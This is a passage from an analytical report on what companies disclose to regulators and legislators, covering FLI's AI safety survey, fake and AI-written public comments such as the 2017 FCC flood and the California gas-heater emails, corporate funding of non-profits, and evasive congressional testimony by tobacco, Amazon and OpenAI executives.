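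The usual explanations for silence fit only part of the survey. A company knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, so Dye's argument hardly applies, except that FLI can't tell whether its email reached anyone who could answer. Gathering answers also takes time, and companies had 18 days to respond in autumn 2025. Verrecchia's argument is more plausible for details of security or testing methods than for a promise to acknowledge a complaint within a week.

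Chinese companies may have a further reason not to answer. FLI notes that Chinese regulation relies less on voluntary public commitments, so Alibaba and DeepSeek may care more about satisfying their regulators than the public. That can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai, also Chinese, has answered every time since summer 2025.

A company may also refuse because of who is asking. FLI campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that opposes the ban may not want to give FLI's grades authority by taking part. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked xAI about the winter 2025 edition, it got an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai didn't immediately reply to the newspaper, though all three had answered FLI's survey,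 so silence towards any one asker is weak evidence.

The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. Treating a lack of reports as mildly good news can reward companies for silence, since a company with no reporting channel may also produce no reports.

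The most likely explanation for most of the silence is that it does companies very little harm. News coverage could increase that harm, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) did report that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. But a company can blame a low grade on any of its many possible causes.

### What the answers and grades are worth

The answers are self-reported. FLI states that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The unravelling argument assumes that the listener can check the facts, so it fails here even without the problems of trade secrets and trusting readers. Some answers link to a published policy, which readers can compare with the answer. A tick beside "Conducted at least one full live emergency response drill" is harder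 to check, although a former employee could expose a false one.

The scoring is open to several objections. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own statement in favour of the superintelligence ban, so a company that disagrees with the statement can lose credit for "information sharing" without withholding any information. FLI also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, so outsiders can't work out how much any survey answer mattered. Small differences in rank mean little, since Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba by 0.01 points and a single reviewer could have reversed the order by changing one grade.

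The published report also contains mistakes that affect anyone using the answers. It repeats Google DeepMind's comment about Gemini 3.1 Pro under OpenAI's name, so readers can't tell what OpenAI said about changing its own model after testing. It describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether external tests came before or after wide internal use, but a second company's published answer is "before." OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text. FLI deserves some credit for publishing the evidence alongside the grades, because outsiders couldn't find these mistakes otherwise.

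When grades are based on disclosure, it is hard to distinguish a merely secretive company from one with poor safety practices, as FLI acknowledges. Such grades can also overrate a company that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it. Reviewers could correct for this at Meta, where they judged the whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They could do so because evidence about Meta's conduct was already public. There is no such public evidence for most of the practices in the survey.

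## Mass, fake and machine-written comments

An official who doubts a firm's account can check it against the other comments. If a charity and thousands of residents make the same point as the firm, the firm seems less likely to have made it up. But this helps only if the other commenters exist and reached their views independently, and if the official has time to read them.

Suppose the battery maker wants to stop a new safety rule. It could:

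- ask its customers to write to the agency, and offer them a draft letter
- pay a contractor who sends letters in the names of people who never agreed to it
- give money to the motorists' club, which then comments in its own name
- send the agency 4,000 pages of test data.

A letter-writing campaign can be honest. The customers are real and chose to sign, although their number mostly reflects how many people the firm asked. The campaign misleads only an official who treats it as an opinion poll. Letters in stolen or invented names misrepresent public opinion, because the supposed signers were never asked or don't exist. The motorists' club may sincerely oppose the rule, but an official who doesn't know about its funding will think its view more independent than it is. Both the false letters and the hidden funding are astroturfing, which means presenting paid or organised advocacy as spontaneous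 public opinion. The test data may be entirely accurate and cause trouble only because there is too much for anyone to read.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC was deciding whether to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the comments and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. The figures below come from *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press story about her findings.

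| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working for a broadband industry campaign | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown, with many addresses outside the US | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

About four in five comments were fake, and slightly more than half of the fakes opposed what the industry wanted. One teenager sent nearly as many fake comments as the industry's contractors, so a large number of fake comments doesn't by itself show that a large firm sent them.

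The industry's money came through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, according to Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021). The group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Internal documents show the campaign aimed to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The word "cover" suggests the organisers expected him to favour repeal anyway and wanted to make the decision easier to defend.

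The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to use gift cards and prize draws to attract people to a website, then ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of the lead generators made up the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain of contractors. The industry group's political consultancy passed the work to a second company, which passed it to a small advertising firm. The advertising firm said it had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from records stolen and posted online in 2016. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC proposal.

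James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But she found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Three layers of contractors separated the industry from the false names, which made it easy for the companies not to know about them. Firms can't plead ignorance under the FCC's truthfulness rule, but the rule doesn't cover most rulemakings. Three of the contractors, lead generators responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, which is more than the industry group had spent on the whole campaign.

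### Non-profits that take a firm's money

A US company can legally give money to a charity that comments on regulation, and officials will rarely know about it. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tried to measure how such gifts relate to what charities tell regulators. They matched tax records of grants from large American companies' charitable foundations to comments that organisations sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. The sample includes about 16,000 comments from companies and 52,000 from non-profits that had received a grant from at least one of the foundations.

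Firms tend to support groups that share their interests. A drug company and a patients' charity will often comment on the same health rules whether or not the company funds the charity. To allow for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of firm and non-profit across years. The two were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a grant or the year after it. In their strictest test, they found no such link for grants made the year after the comments, which makes it less likely that firms were rewarding groups for comments already made.

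Bertrand and colleagues put the increase at 76%. In an average year, 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule, and a recent grant added 0.133 percentage points. But that average includes millions of pairs with no connection. The paper's figures imply that pairs with a recent grant commented on the same rule about 1.3% of the time. Compared with that rate, an extra 0.133 points is an increase of only about a tenth.

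Bertrand and colleagues also used software to compare the vocabulary of the comments. After a grant, the non-profit's wording moved closer to the firm's by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small and only weakly significant shift. They separately measured how negative each comment was and found no link with grants. This makes it unlikely that the non-profits were using the firms' vocabulary to argue the opposite case, and gives no sign that the money made their tone more like the donor's.

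Agencies seemed to pay more attention to firms whose grantees had also commented. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to such a firm's comment. At agencies that regularly name commenters, the firm was more than twice as likely to be named. Controlling for spending on lobbyists made no difference. But an agency may discuss a comment at length in order to reject it. The effect on naming was also much smaller when Bertrand and colleagues included agencies that seldom name anyone.

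A grant might buy a group's opinion or help the group express one it already held. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to get housing and credit for poorer families. The next year the bank and the institute both objected to a mortgage rule, partly because large down payments would shut out borrowers. The institute had an obvious reason of its own to say this, and Bertrand and colleagues don't accuse anyone of deception. Another of their examples, the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, looks worse. It used to call soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began calling the evidence "unclear" around the time it received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation.

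Even a grant that changes nobody's mind can mislead an official, because she hears from the sincere groups that the firm funded and not from equally sincere groups that couldn't afford to write. A grant can also undermine the rule about advice against interest, because an environmental group's support for a chemical is much weaker evidence if the manufacturer secretly funds the group. In a leaked email about getting outsiders to defend the weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

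The study covers only grants from corporate foundations. Companies can also give directly, which is harder to trace, so the practice may be more common than the data show. Investigations of particular groups can fill some of the gap, but the groups' opponents often carry them out. For example, in *Disinformation Echo Chamber* (2026), the campaign group Consumer Watchdog alleges that organisations connected to utilities provide all the funding for Wildfire Victims First, a coalition that presents itself as a grassroots movement of survivors. Consumer Watchdog opposes the coalition over how much utilities should pay when they cause fires.

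### Submissions too long to read

A firm can also wear an agency down while writing in its own name. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term "information capture" for gaining control over a rule by supplying far more material than the firm needs to make its point. This doesn't require bad intentions or officials who sympathise with the firm.

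Wagner traces the problem to US administrative law. An agency must consider everything it receives, however long. A court may overturn a rule if the agency has dealt inadequately with a significant comment, so a firm that might sue later has good reason to include every objection it can think of. Appeal courts prevent this by limiting the page count, margins and even font size of briefs, but agencies have no such limits. Groups with less money have to read the same material to answer it, and many eventually give up. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces the threat of a lawsuit mainly from the side that wrote it.

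Overload can even let a firm hide damaging information in an accurate and complete answer. The battery maker could put its fourth study, the worrying one, on page 3,100 of its test data, and the agency might never find it. Wagner cites two economists, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, who wrote in the 1970s that if a firm can't legally withhold a damaging item, it should "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

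One researcher spent 26 working days checking the sources behind 105 pages of the tobacco companies' 1,521-page response to Britain's consultation on plain packs. At that pace, checking the whole response would take about 375 working days, or roughly a year and a half.

*Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study by Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, counted contacts and comments on the EPA's limits for toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposal, industry contacted it informally an average of 84 times per rule, compared with 0.7 times for public interest groups. Industry then sent about 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups sent 4%. The record was lopsided, but these figures don't show that anyone flooded the agency on purpose, since the firms had to comply with the rules and knew the most about their own plants.

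### The emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules to favour electric heating over gas. The rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The district expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board rejected the rules seven to five, after tens of thousands of emails opposing them.

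Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces more than 20,000 of the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message.

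The district's staff were suspicious and contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it.

The three denials are good evidence that some of the messages were sent without the supposed sender's consent, but they are almost no help in estimating how many. Even if the five replies were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so three in five can't reliably be scaled up to 12,000 false messages out of 20,000. The 170 people who didn't reply are a bigger problem. If all of them had really written, fewer than 2% of the messages checked were false, and if none had, almost 99% were.

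The five may not have been typical either. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name is probably more likely to reply than someone with nothing to report. A person who clicked through a form weeks earlier may not recognise the letter it produced. On the other hand, an invented person can't reply at all. Staff had also reviewed the emails' wording and technical data before contacting anyone, and if they picked the most suspicious ones, the sample would exaggerate the problem. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

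It is also unclear who paid. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, didn't answer when the Los Angeles Times asked him. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. But the lobbying firm has more than 100 clients, Klink also has his own business, and estate agents' associations and chambers of commerce opposed the rules too. A large firm may have paid for the campaign, but no public evidence establishes that one did.

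Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) lists the funder among the remaining unknowns. State lawmakers made a similar request to the attorney general in March. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) quotes one of them, Senator Ben Allen, saying Californians deserve to know whose interests the organisers were serving.

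Officials elsewhere have reported similar episodes. CiviClick also sent emails in favour of a gas pipeline in North Carolina in 2025, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) says that constituents there told local officials they had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, residents said the same about comments on pollution rules. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg story saying that, by June 2026, large numbers of comments on energy projects and environmental rules were often produced by automation and AI. Much of the detail about particular cases comes from the Sierra Club, which supported the California rules.

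### AI-written text and false names

A comment is fake if the person named on it didn't agree to send it, whether or not AI wrote it. People often discuss these cases as though using AI were the offence. But if a resident asks a chatbot to set out her objection to a furnace fee, then reads the letter and sends it, her comment is genuine. A letter that a contractor writes himself and signs with her name without asking is fake. CiviClick advertises AI tools that help people write individual letters, but nobody has established how the California campaign used them.

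AI makes false names harder to detect. Schneier on Security (2021) points out that the 2017 fakes were discovered because they were relatively crude. Software can now word each fake comment differently, so investigators can no longer rely on finding the same sentences thousands of times.

AI can also make an honest campaign misleading. When 20,000 people sign the same form letter, an official can see that it took each of them a few seconds. If AI rewrites the letter 20,000 times, she may think that each person wrote their own. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public comment has always relied on people having to make some effort, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

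### Does volume change decisions?

In US federal rulemaking, the number of comments has little legal weight. An agency has to respond to significant points, and one detailed letter can raise a point that a million identical ones do not. The figures suggest that agencies don't simply count comments. Industry sent about 20 times as many comments on the toxic air rules as public interest groups did, but the EPA's later changes favoured industry by four to one. In the European data on hazardous chemicals, industry sent 73% of the comments and opposed nearly all the proposals, but the Commission still regulated more than half of the substances. The FCC repealed net neutrality even though more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it.

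Industry's four-to-one advantage is still large, but this evidence doesn't establish what caused it. It may come from the quality of industry's comments, those 84 earlier contacts or the threat of lawsuits. The FCC's leadership may also have made up its mind before the comments arrived.

Mass campaigns may also matter in ways that a count of rule changes would miss. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that if ordinary people have any voice in agencies' decisions, it is through organised campaigns, because individuals acting alone cannot influence national policy.

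Local boards are probably easier to sway. Some members of the South Coast board are elected politicians, and the district usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, so 20,000 emails stood out. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The vote was seven to five, so the emails would have needed to change only two members' minds to decide it.

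But the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. Both sides also have an interest in saying the emails were decisive. CiviClick and Klink sell such campaigns, and supporters of the rules would rather have lost to fake opposition than to real opposition. Even if every email was genuine, the senders were only about one in 850 of the people the district serves.

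### What the remedies would cost genuine commenters

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Higgins of Louisiana introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would require federal agencies to check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, defined as large numbers of identical or substantively identical comments that different people send in an organised effort. They could publish one sample with the number of matching comments. The bill describes mass comments as a vital part of rulemaking and states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider them.

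Checking that the sender is human could stop a program from submitting millions of comments, but it wouldn't stop a person from entering somebody else's name. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a ZIP code, which is quick and reveals little, but the lead generators in 2017 had copied people's addresses along with their names.

Asking each sender to confirm by email would catch more false names but also discard many real comments. If the South Coast district had counted only confirmed messages, it would have kept two of the 175 it checked and thrown out every genuine one among the 170 whose listed senders did not reply. People might confirm more readily at the moment of sending, but each extra step will put some off, and some will worry about where their personal details end up. Online comments are especially useful to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities,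 who may find it hard to attend a meeting.

Grouping duplicates saves officials time and doesn't harm most commenters. But someone may add a paragraph to a form letter about battery safety, describing a fire in her garage. If the agency's software groups her letter with the standard text, the public may see only another person's copy, and an official who reads only the sample will miss her account, which may be the most useful evidence submitted.

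Rules about machine-written text could exclude even more people. SB 1159, a California bill that Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that AI systems are not "members of the public". This would not harm residents if officials applied it only to autonomous programs, but if they applied it to any letter that sounds like a chatbot, they could dismiss people who used one because they write poorly or speak little English. The federal bill would instead have each agency set its own policy on comments whose substance comes mainly from software. It would also give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, two years to report on how common these comments are and how to identify them.

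The federal bill doesn't require anyone to disclose who paid for a campaign. An agency could verify that every sender was human, group all the duplicates and still not know that a company had funded the campaign, or had given money to the charity whose letter seemed most independent. Asking organisers and organisations to name their funders would address this directly and require nothing of individual commenters. It could be unfair to a small charity whose opinions weren't changed by a grant, since officials might still discount its comment.

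Disclosure would also help with Wagner's main proposal for dealing with overload. She suggests that courts defer to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part throughout, and examine a rule much more closely when one side dominated. Under that test, a firm that wanted its preferred rule to survive in court would have a new reason to pay non-profits to comment. Judges could mistake those comments for balanced participation unless they knew who had paid for them.

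## Testimony and written answers to legislators

A firm can spend weeks wording its response to a consultation or survey. At a hearing, however, a legislator can question the chief executive in person and repeat the question if the answer doesn't address it, though the legislator has very little time to do so.

Before a hearing in the US Congress, the committee usually sends each witness an invitation, sometimes with a list of questions, and the witness returns a written statement. At the hearing, witnesses summarise their statements in five or ten minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, typically for five minutes each, including their own remarks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of a hearing with four executives from AI and computing firms, lists 22 senators as present. If each had used five minutes, the questioning would have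 taken less than two hours, or under half an hour per witness.

Afterwards, members can also send written questions, known as questions for the record. Nine senators sent them to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after that hearing. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, so the answer to a question for a witness may be written by someone who never testified.

A committee can also ask for documents. In 1994 members of a House subcommittee pressed tobacco executives until they agreed to hand over animal research, notes and internal memos. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that one executive refused to include "proprietary" material and was threatened with a subpoena.

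### What a prosecutor has to prove

Three federal offences matter most for testimony.

| Offence | Oath needed? | What the prosecutor must prove | Is a literally true answer safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement (section 1001) | No | The witness knew the statement was false, and it was material | Usually |
| Perjury (section 1621) | Yes | The witness deliberately gave false testimony on a material point | Yes |
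| Obstructing Congress (section 1505) | No | The witness knew of the inquiry and tried to impede it for an improper purpose, for instance by misleading it or withholding documents | Not always |

Perjury carries the same five-year maximum sentence as section 1001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018). Section 1001 covers written submissions as well as speech, as the lawyer Borden (2018) points out. Errors caused by confusion, mistake or faulty memory are not perjury, according to the Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2014).

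The Supreme Court made perjury still harder to prove in 1973, when it overturned the conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he left out that he had also had one himself. The court held that a literally true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner has to notice the gap and ask again. A lawyer in a courtroom can usually ask a follow-up question, but a member of Congress often can't when their five minutes are nearly over.

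Convictions for lying to Congress are very rare. The Federalist quotes a 2007 article by the attorney P.J. Meitl, who found that only six people had been convicted of perjury or related charges in relation to Congress in sixty years. Prosecutors accused the baseball player Roger Clemens of lying to Congress about steroids. According to Verdict (2013), a legal commentary site, the government spent almost a decade and several million dollars on the case, which ended in a mistrial and then an acquittal. A few people have been convicted since, including Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who pleaded guilty in 2018.

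We can't infer how often witnesses lie from six convictions, because honest testimony, careful evasion and unpunished lies all leave the count unchanged. But the law gives a witness with something to hide good reason to avoid a plain falsehood. He can instead answer a narrower question than the one asked, describe the company's policy when the member asked about its practice, or state a belief. If none of these works, he can promise to look into the matter and reply in writing after the cameras have gone.

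### The tobacco executives of 1994

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven US tobacco companies testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows that some of them worded their other denials carefully. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said, "We do not manipulate nicotine to addict smokers." This denies a motive but leaves open whether the company adjusted nicotine for another reason, such as taste. William Campbell of Philip Morris went further, saying his company did not manipulate nicotine levels at all. As proof of good faith, he cited the FDA's tour of a Philip Morris plant, which the company had allowed voluntarily.

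Both men also used a strict standard for addiction. Campbell said that nobody gets drunk on cigarettes. Johnston asked whether people would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked or one who had just taken heroin. If addiction requires intoxication, nicotine isn't addictive, regardless of what the companies' own research had found.

Contrary evidence came out almost immediately. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied 4,000 pages of the company's documents. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* quotes a memo in which the company's general counsel wrote that "we are in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* reported that the leaked papers suggested senior executives at Brown & Williamson and its parent, BAT, had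 known nicotine was addictive by the early 1960s. In November 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research whom Brown & Williamson had fired, testified in a lawsuit that its chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress about whether he believed nicotine was addictive.

Congressman Marty Meehan, a former prosecutor, asked the Justice Department to investigate. In his letter, which Frontline reproduces, he argued that the evidence "strongly suggests" perjury. The department considered the charge but dropped it because it is difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief".

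To show that the executives had lied about their beliefs, prosecutors would have had to prove what each man thought in April 1994. A lawyer's memo from three decades earlier is good evidence of what Brown & Williamson knew, but much weaker evidence of what Sandefur believed, and almost no evidence of what the heads of the other six companies believed. Wigand could speak about Sandefur directly, but the company was suing him, and a defence lawyer would have used the lawsuit to attack his credibility.

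Prosecutors turned to other possible crimes, including false statements to the FDA about a tobacco plant that Brown & Williamson had bred to contain twice the usual nicotine. The Justice Department dropped the whole criminal investigation in September 1999, after five years, without charging any of the seven executives with perjury. The investigation had produced one misdemeanour conviction, of a small Californian company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999).

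On the same day, the department filed a civil racketeering suit against the companies. It accused them of a 45-year conspiracy to mislead the public about smoking, so the case didn't depend on what seven men had believed when they testified. A civil suit also requires less proof than a criminal prosecution. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken the racketeering law.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

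In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee was investigating whether Amazon used data about independent sellers on its site to develop competing products. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, whether it did. The table shows the company's answers over the next 15 months, as the House Judiciary Committee (2022) described them.

| Date | Who answered | What Amazon said |
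|---|---|---|
| July 16, 2019 | Sutton, under oath | It does not use "any seller data" to compete with sellers |
| Later in the same hearing | Sutton, under oath | It does not use "individual seller data" to compete directly with them |
| July 26, 2019 | David Zapolsky, general counsel, by letter | It does use aggregated data, such as total sales, but prohibits the use of data on individual sellers |
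| July 29, 2020 | Jeff Bezos, chief executive, under oath | It has a policy against using seller-specific data, but he can't guarantee that nobody has ever violated it |
| October 4, 2020 | Brian Huseman, vice president, by letter | Its records on two products show that one former employee used only aggregate data |

Sutton's first answer, read in its ordinary sense, was wrong, as Zapolsky's letter shows. He narrowed it after the subcommittee's chairman, David Cicilline, reminded him that he was under oath. A jury might have seen the first answer as an honest mistake.

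The narrower answer depends on what "aggregated" means. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that one seller had made 99.95% of the sales of a type of car-trunk organizer, and that Amazon still counted the figures as aggregate because another party had made the rest. The newspaper also interviewed more than 20 former employees of Amazon's own-brand business. Some said that staff commonly used data on individual sellers and discussed it openly in meetings.

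Bezos's reply was more candid than Sutton's, since he admitted he didn't know whether staff had followed the policy. He also told the committee that Amazon was investigating, and agreed to report the outcome. The committee received a three-page letter with one sentence of relevant findings two days before its staff published their report. Ken Buck, a Republican member, had asked in writing for a list of every alleged violation. Amazon answered that it trains its employees, audits its systems and takes appropriate action.

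In 2021, Politico reported on a 2015 internal audit that had warned Amazon's senior leadership about 4,700 staff with unauthorised access to sellers' data. At least one of them had used that access to improve sales. If the report is right, the company had known about the problem for four years when Sutton testified.

Amazon denied that it had been "intentionally misleading", as Fortune (2020) reported, and argued that the Wall Street Journal had confused different kinds of data, but its account of which kinds changed. In May 2020 it said the newspaper had confused public sales data with the private data that Amazon's policy protected. By October it said the newspaper had confused single-seller data with aggregate data. Its lawyers later told the committee that internal investigations had found no evidence of staff "regularly and intentionally" misusing the data, which does not rule out occasional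 or careless misuse. When the committee asked for the records behind this finding, Amazon refused.

In March 2022 the committee referred Amazon to the Justice Department for possible obstruction of Congress. Obstruction was probably the best charge available, because it can cover misleading statements and withheld documents as well as lies. The Markup's *House Antitrust Committee Accuses Amazon of Lying to Congress* (2022) reported that Amazon denied the accusation and that the department had no comment. No charge has become public since. The referral doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime, because it relies heavily on press reports and former employees, and no court has tested it.

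European regulators achieved more without having to prove that anyone had lied. In December 2022 Amazon accepted legally binding limits on its use of sellers' non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022).

### Sam Altman on licensing, 2023 and 2025

Much of what AI executives tell legislators is opinion about policy. In May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When a senator asked what he would do first, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

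Two years later, Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the development of standards. Three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Tech Policy Press notes that he did support "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

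Altman's position moved between 2023 and 2025, but less than the headlines suggest. According to an automatic transcript by Coconote, he said "disastrous" in reply to a question about copying the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Few executives would welcome a process described like that, and someone could consistently want licences for a few very powerful models and oppose a heavier scheme. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and someone who wanted a licensing agency in 2023 might have been expected to want NIST's standards in 2025.

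Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking audits and risk assessments. He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman told the committee he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks. The blogger thezvi guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

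He may also have changed his mind. ChatGPT had grown from what he called a curiosity into a product with more than 500 million weekly users, and he had seen two more years of how people used it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that his testimony echoed what he had said at its conference that year. So he didn't express this view only to senators, though he could have been repeating a company line in both places.

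The 2023 testimony shouldn't be judged more candid just because it seemed to go against OpenAI's interest, since licensing might have burdened its smaller competitors more. Changed circumstances are the best-supported explanation for the shift, because the new position suited both the company and the committee. That doesn't show that either statement was dishonest, which would depend on Altman's private views at the time, and neither hearing revealed them. The official record of the 2025 hearing shows no oath before his opening statement, but this hardly matters, since section 1001 applies without one and neither opinion could realistically support a prosecution.

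### OpenAI's written answers to senators

Some of the questions senators sent Altman after the 2025 hearing were factual. Senator Edward Markey asked about energy, water and safety. He got some direct answers, including that OpenAI was not using backup diesel generators, and some less informative ones.

| What Markey asked | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Do you use on-site or co-located power generation for your data centers? | It "will consider" both on-site and utility power |
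| How much energy did it take to train GPT-4.1? | Five sentences about efficiency and no figure |
| Do you keep drawing water for cooling when supplies are critically low? | It is "evaluating strategies" for sustainable water use |
| What are you doing about this issue? (under the heading "AI Hallucinations", meaning false output that a model presents as fact) | It has usage policies "designed to protect against potential harms" |

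Usage policies tell customers what they may do with a model, but can't stop it from making things up. Markey's wording was partly to blame, because his previous question was about misuse and OpenAI could have taken "this issue" to mean that. His question about energy was clear. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to keep the figure private, since competitors could use it to estimate how much computing the model had needed, but it didn't say it was declining to answer. By contrast, when a senator asked the chip company AMD about construction delays, its chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the firms building the infrastructure were better placed to answer.

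OpenAI could also avoid a question more easily in writing than Altman could in person. When Cantwell demanded a yes or no about standards, Altman gave a clear enough reply. Senator Jacky Rosen asked in writing whether voluntary cybersecurity standards would help establish trust in AI models, and OpenAI sent three paragraphs about its own security work without answering her question.

None of these replies has to contain a false sentence, so the false-statement law is little help. The committee could have subpoenaed the energy figure, but committees rarely do so over one unanswered question.

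### What others can do with the record

A hearing produces a dated public statement from a named person, which people who know more can contradict. Two days after Sutton testified, The Capitol Forum, a news service, quoted a former Amazon employee who said that looking up sellers' data had been part of the job. Journalists can sometimes check testimony without an insider. Sutton also testified that Amazon used the same criteria to rank its own products and other sellers'. The Markup investigated the search results and found Amazon's own brands and exclusive products ahead of better-rated competitors.

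A witness's successors can also be asked to account for old testimony. By 1998, none of the seven tobacco company witnesses from 1994 still held his post, and new chief executives from five of the companies were due to appear before Congress. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* compared the 1994 testimony with the industry's internal documents and asked how the new executives would reconcile the two.

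This kind of correction is slow and usually needs someone inside the company to talk or leak. Almost three years passed between Sutton's testimony and the committee's referral. One investigator on the tobacco case told Bergman and Zill that the Mafia supplied more informants than the tobacco industry did.

An answer can be checked only if it is specific enough to be wrong. In 2023 Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it engages outside experts before releasing any new system. Former staff and outside testers could dispute both claims. OpenAI never gave the energy figure that Markey asked for, so they have no figure to dispute.

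## What AI companies tell governments and what they tell others

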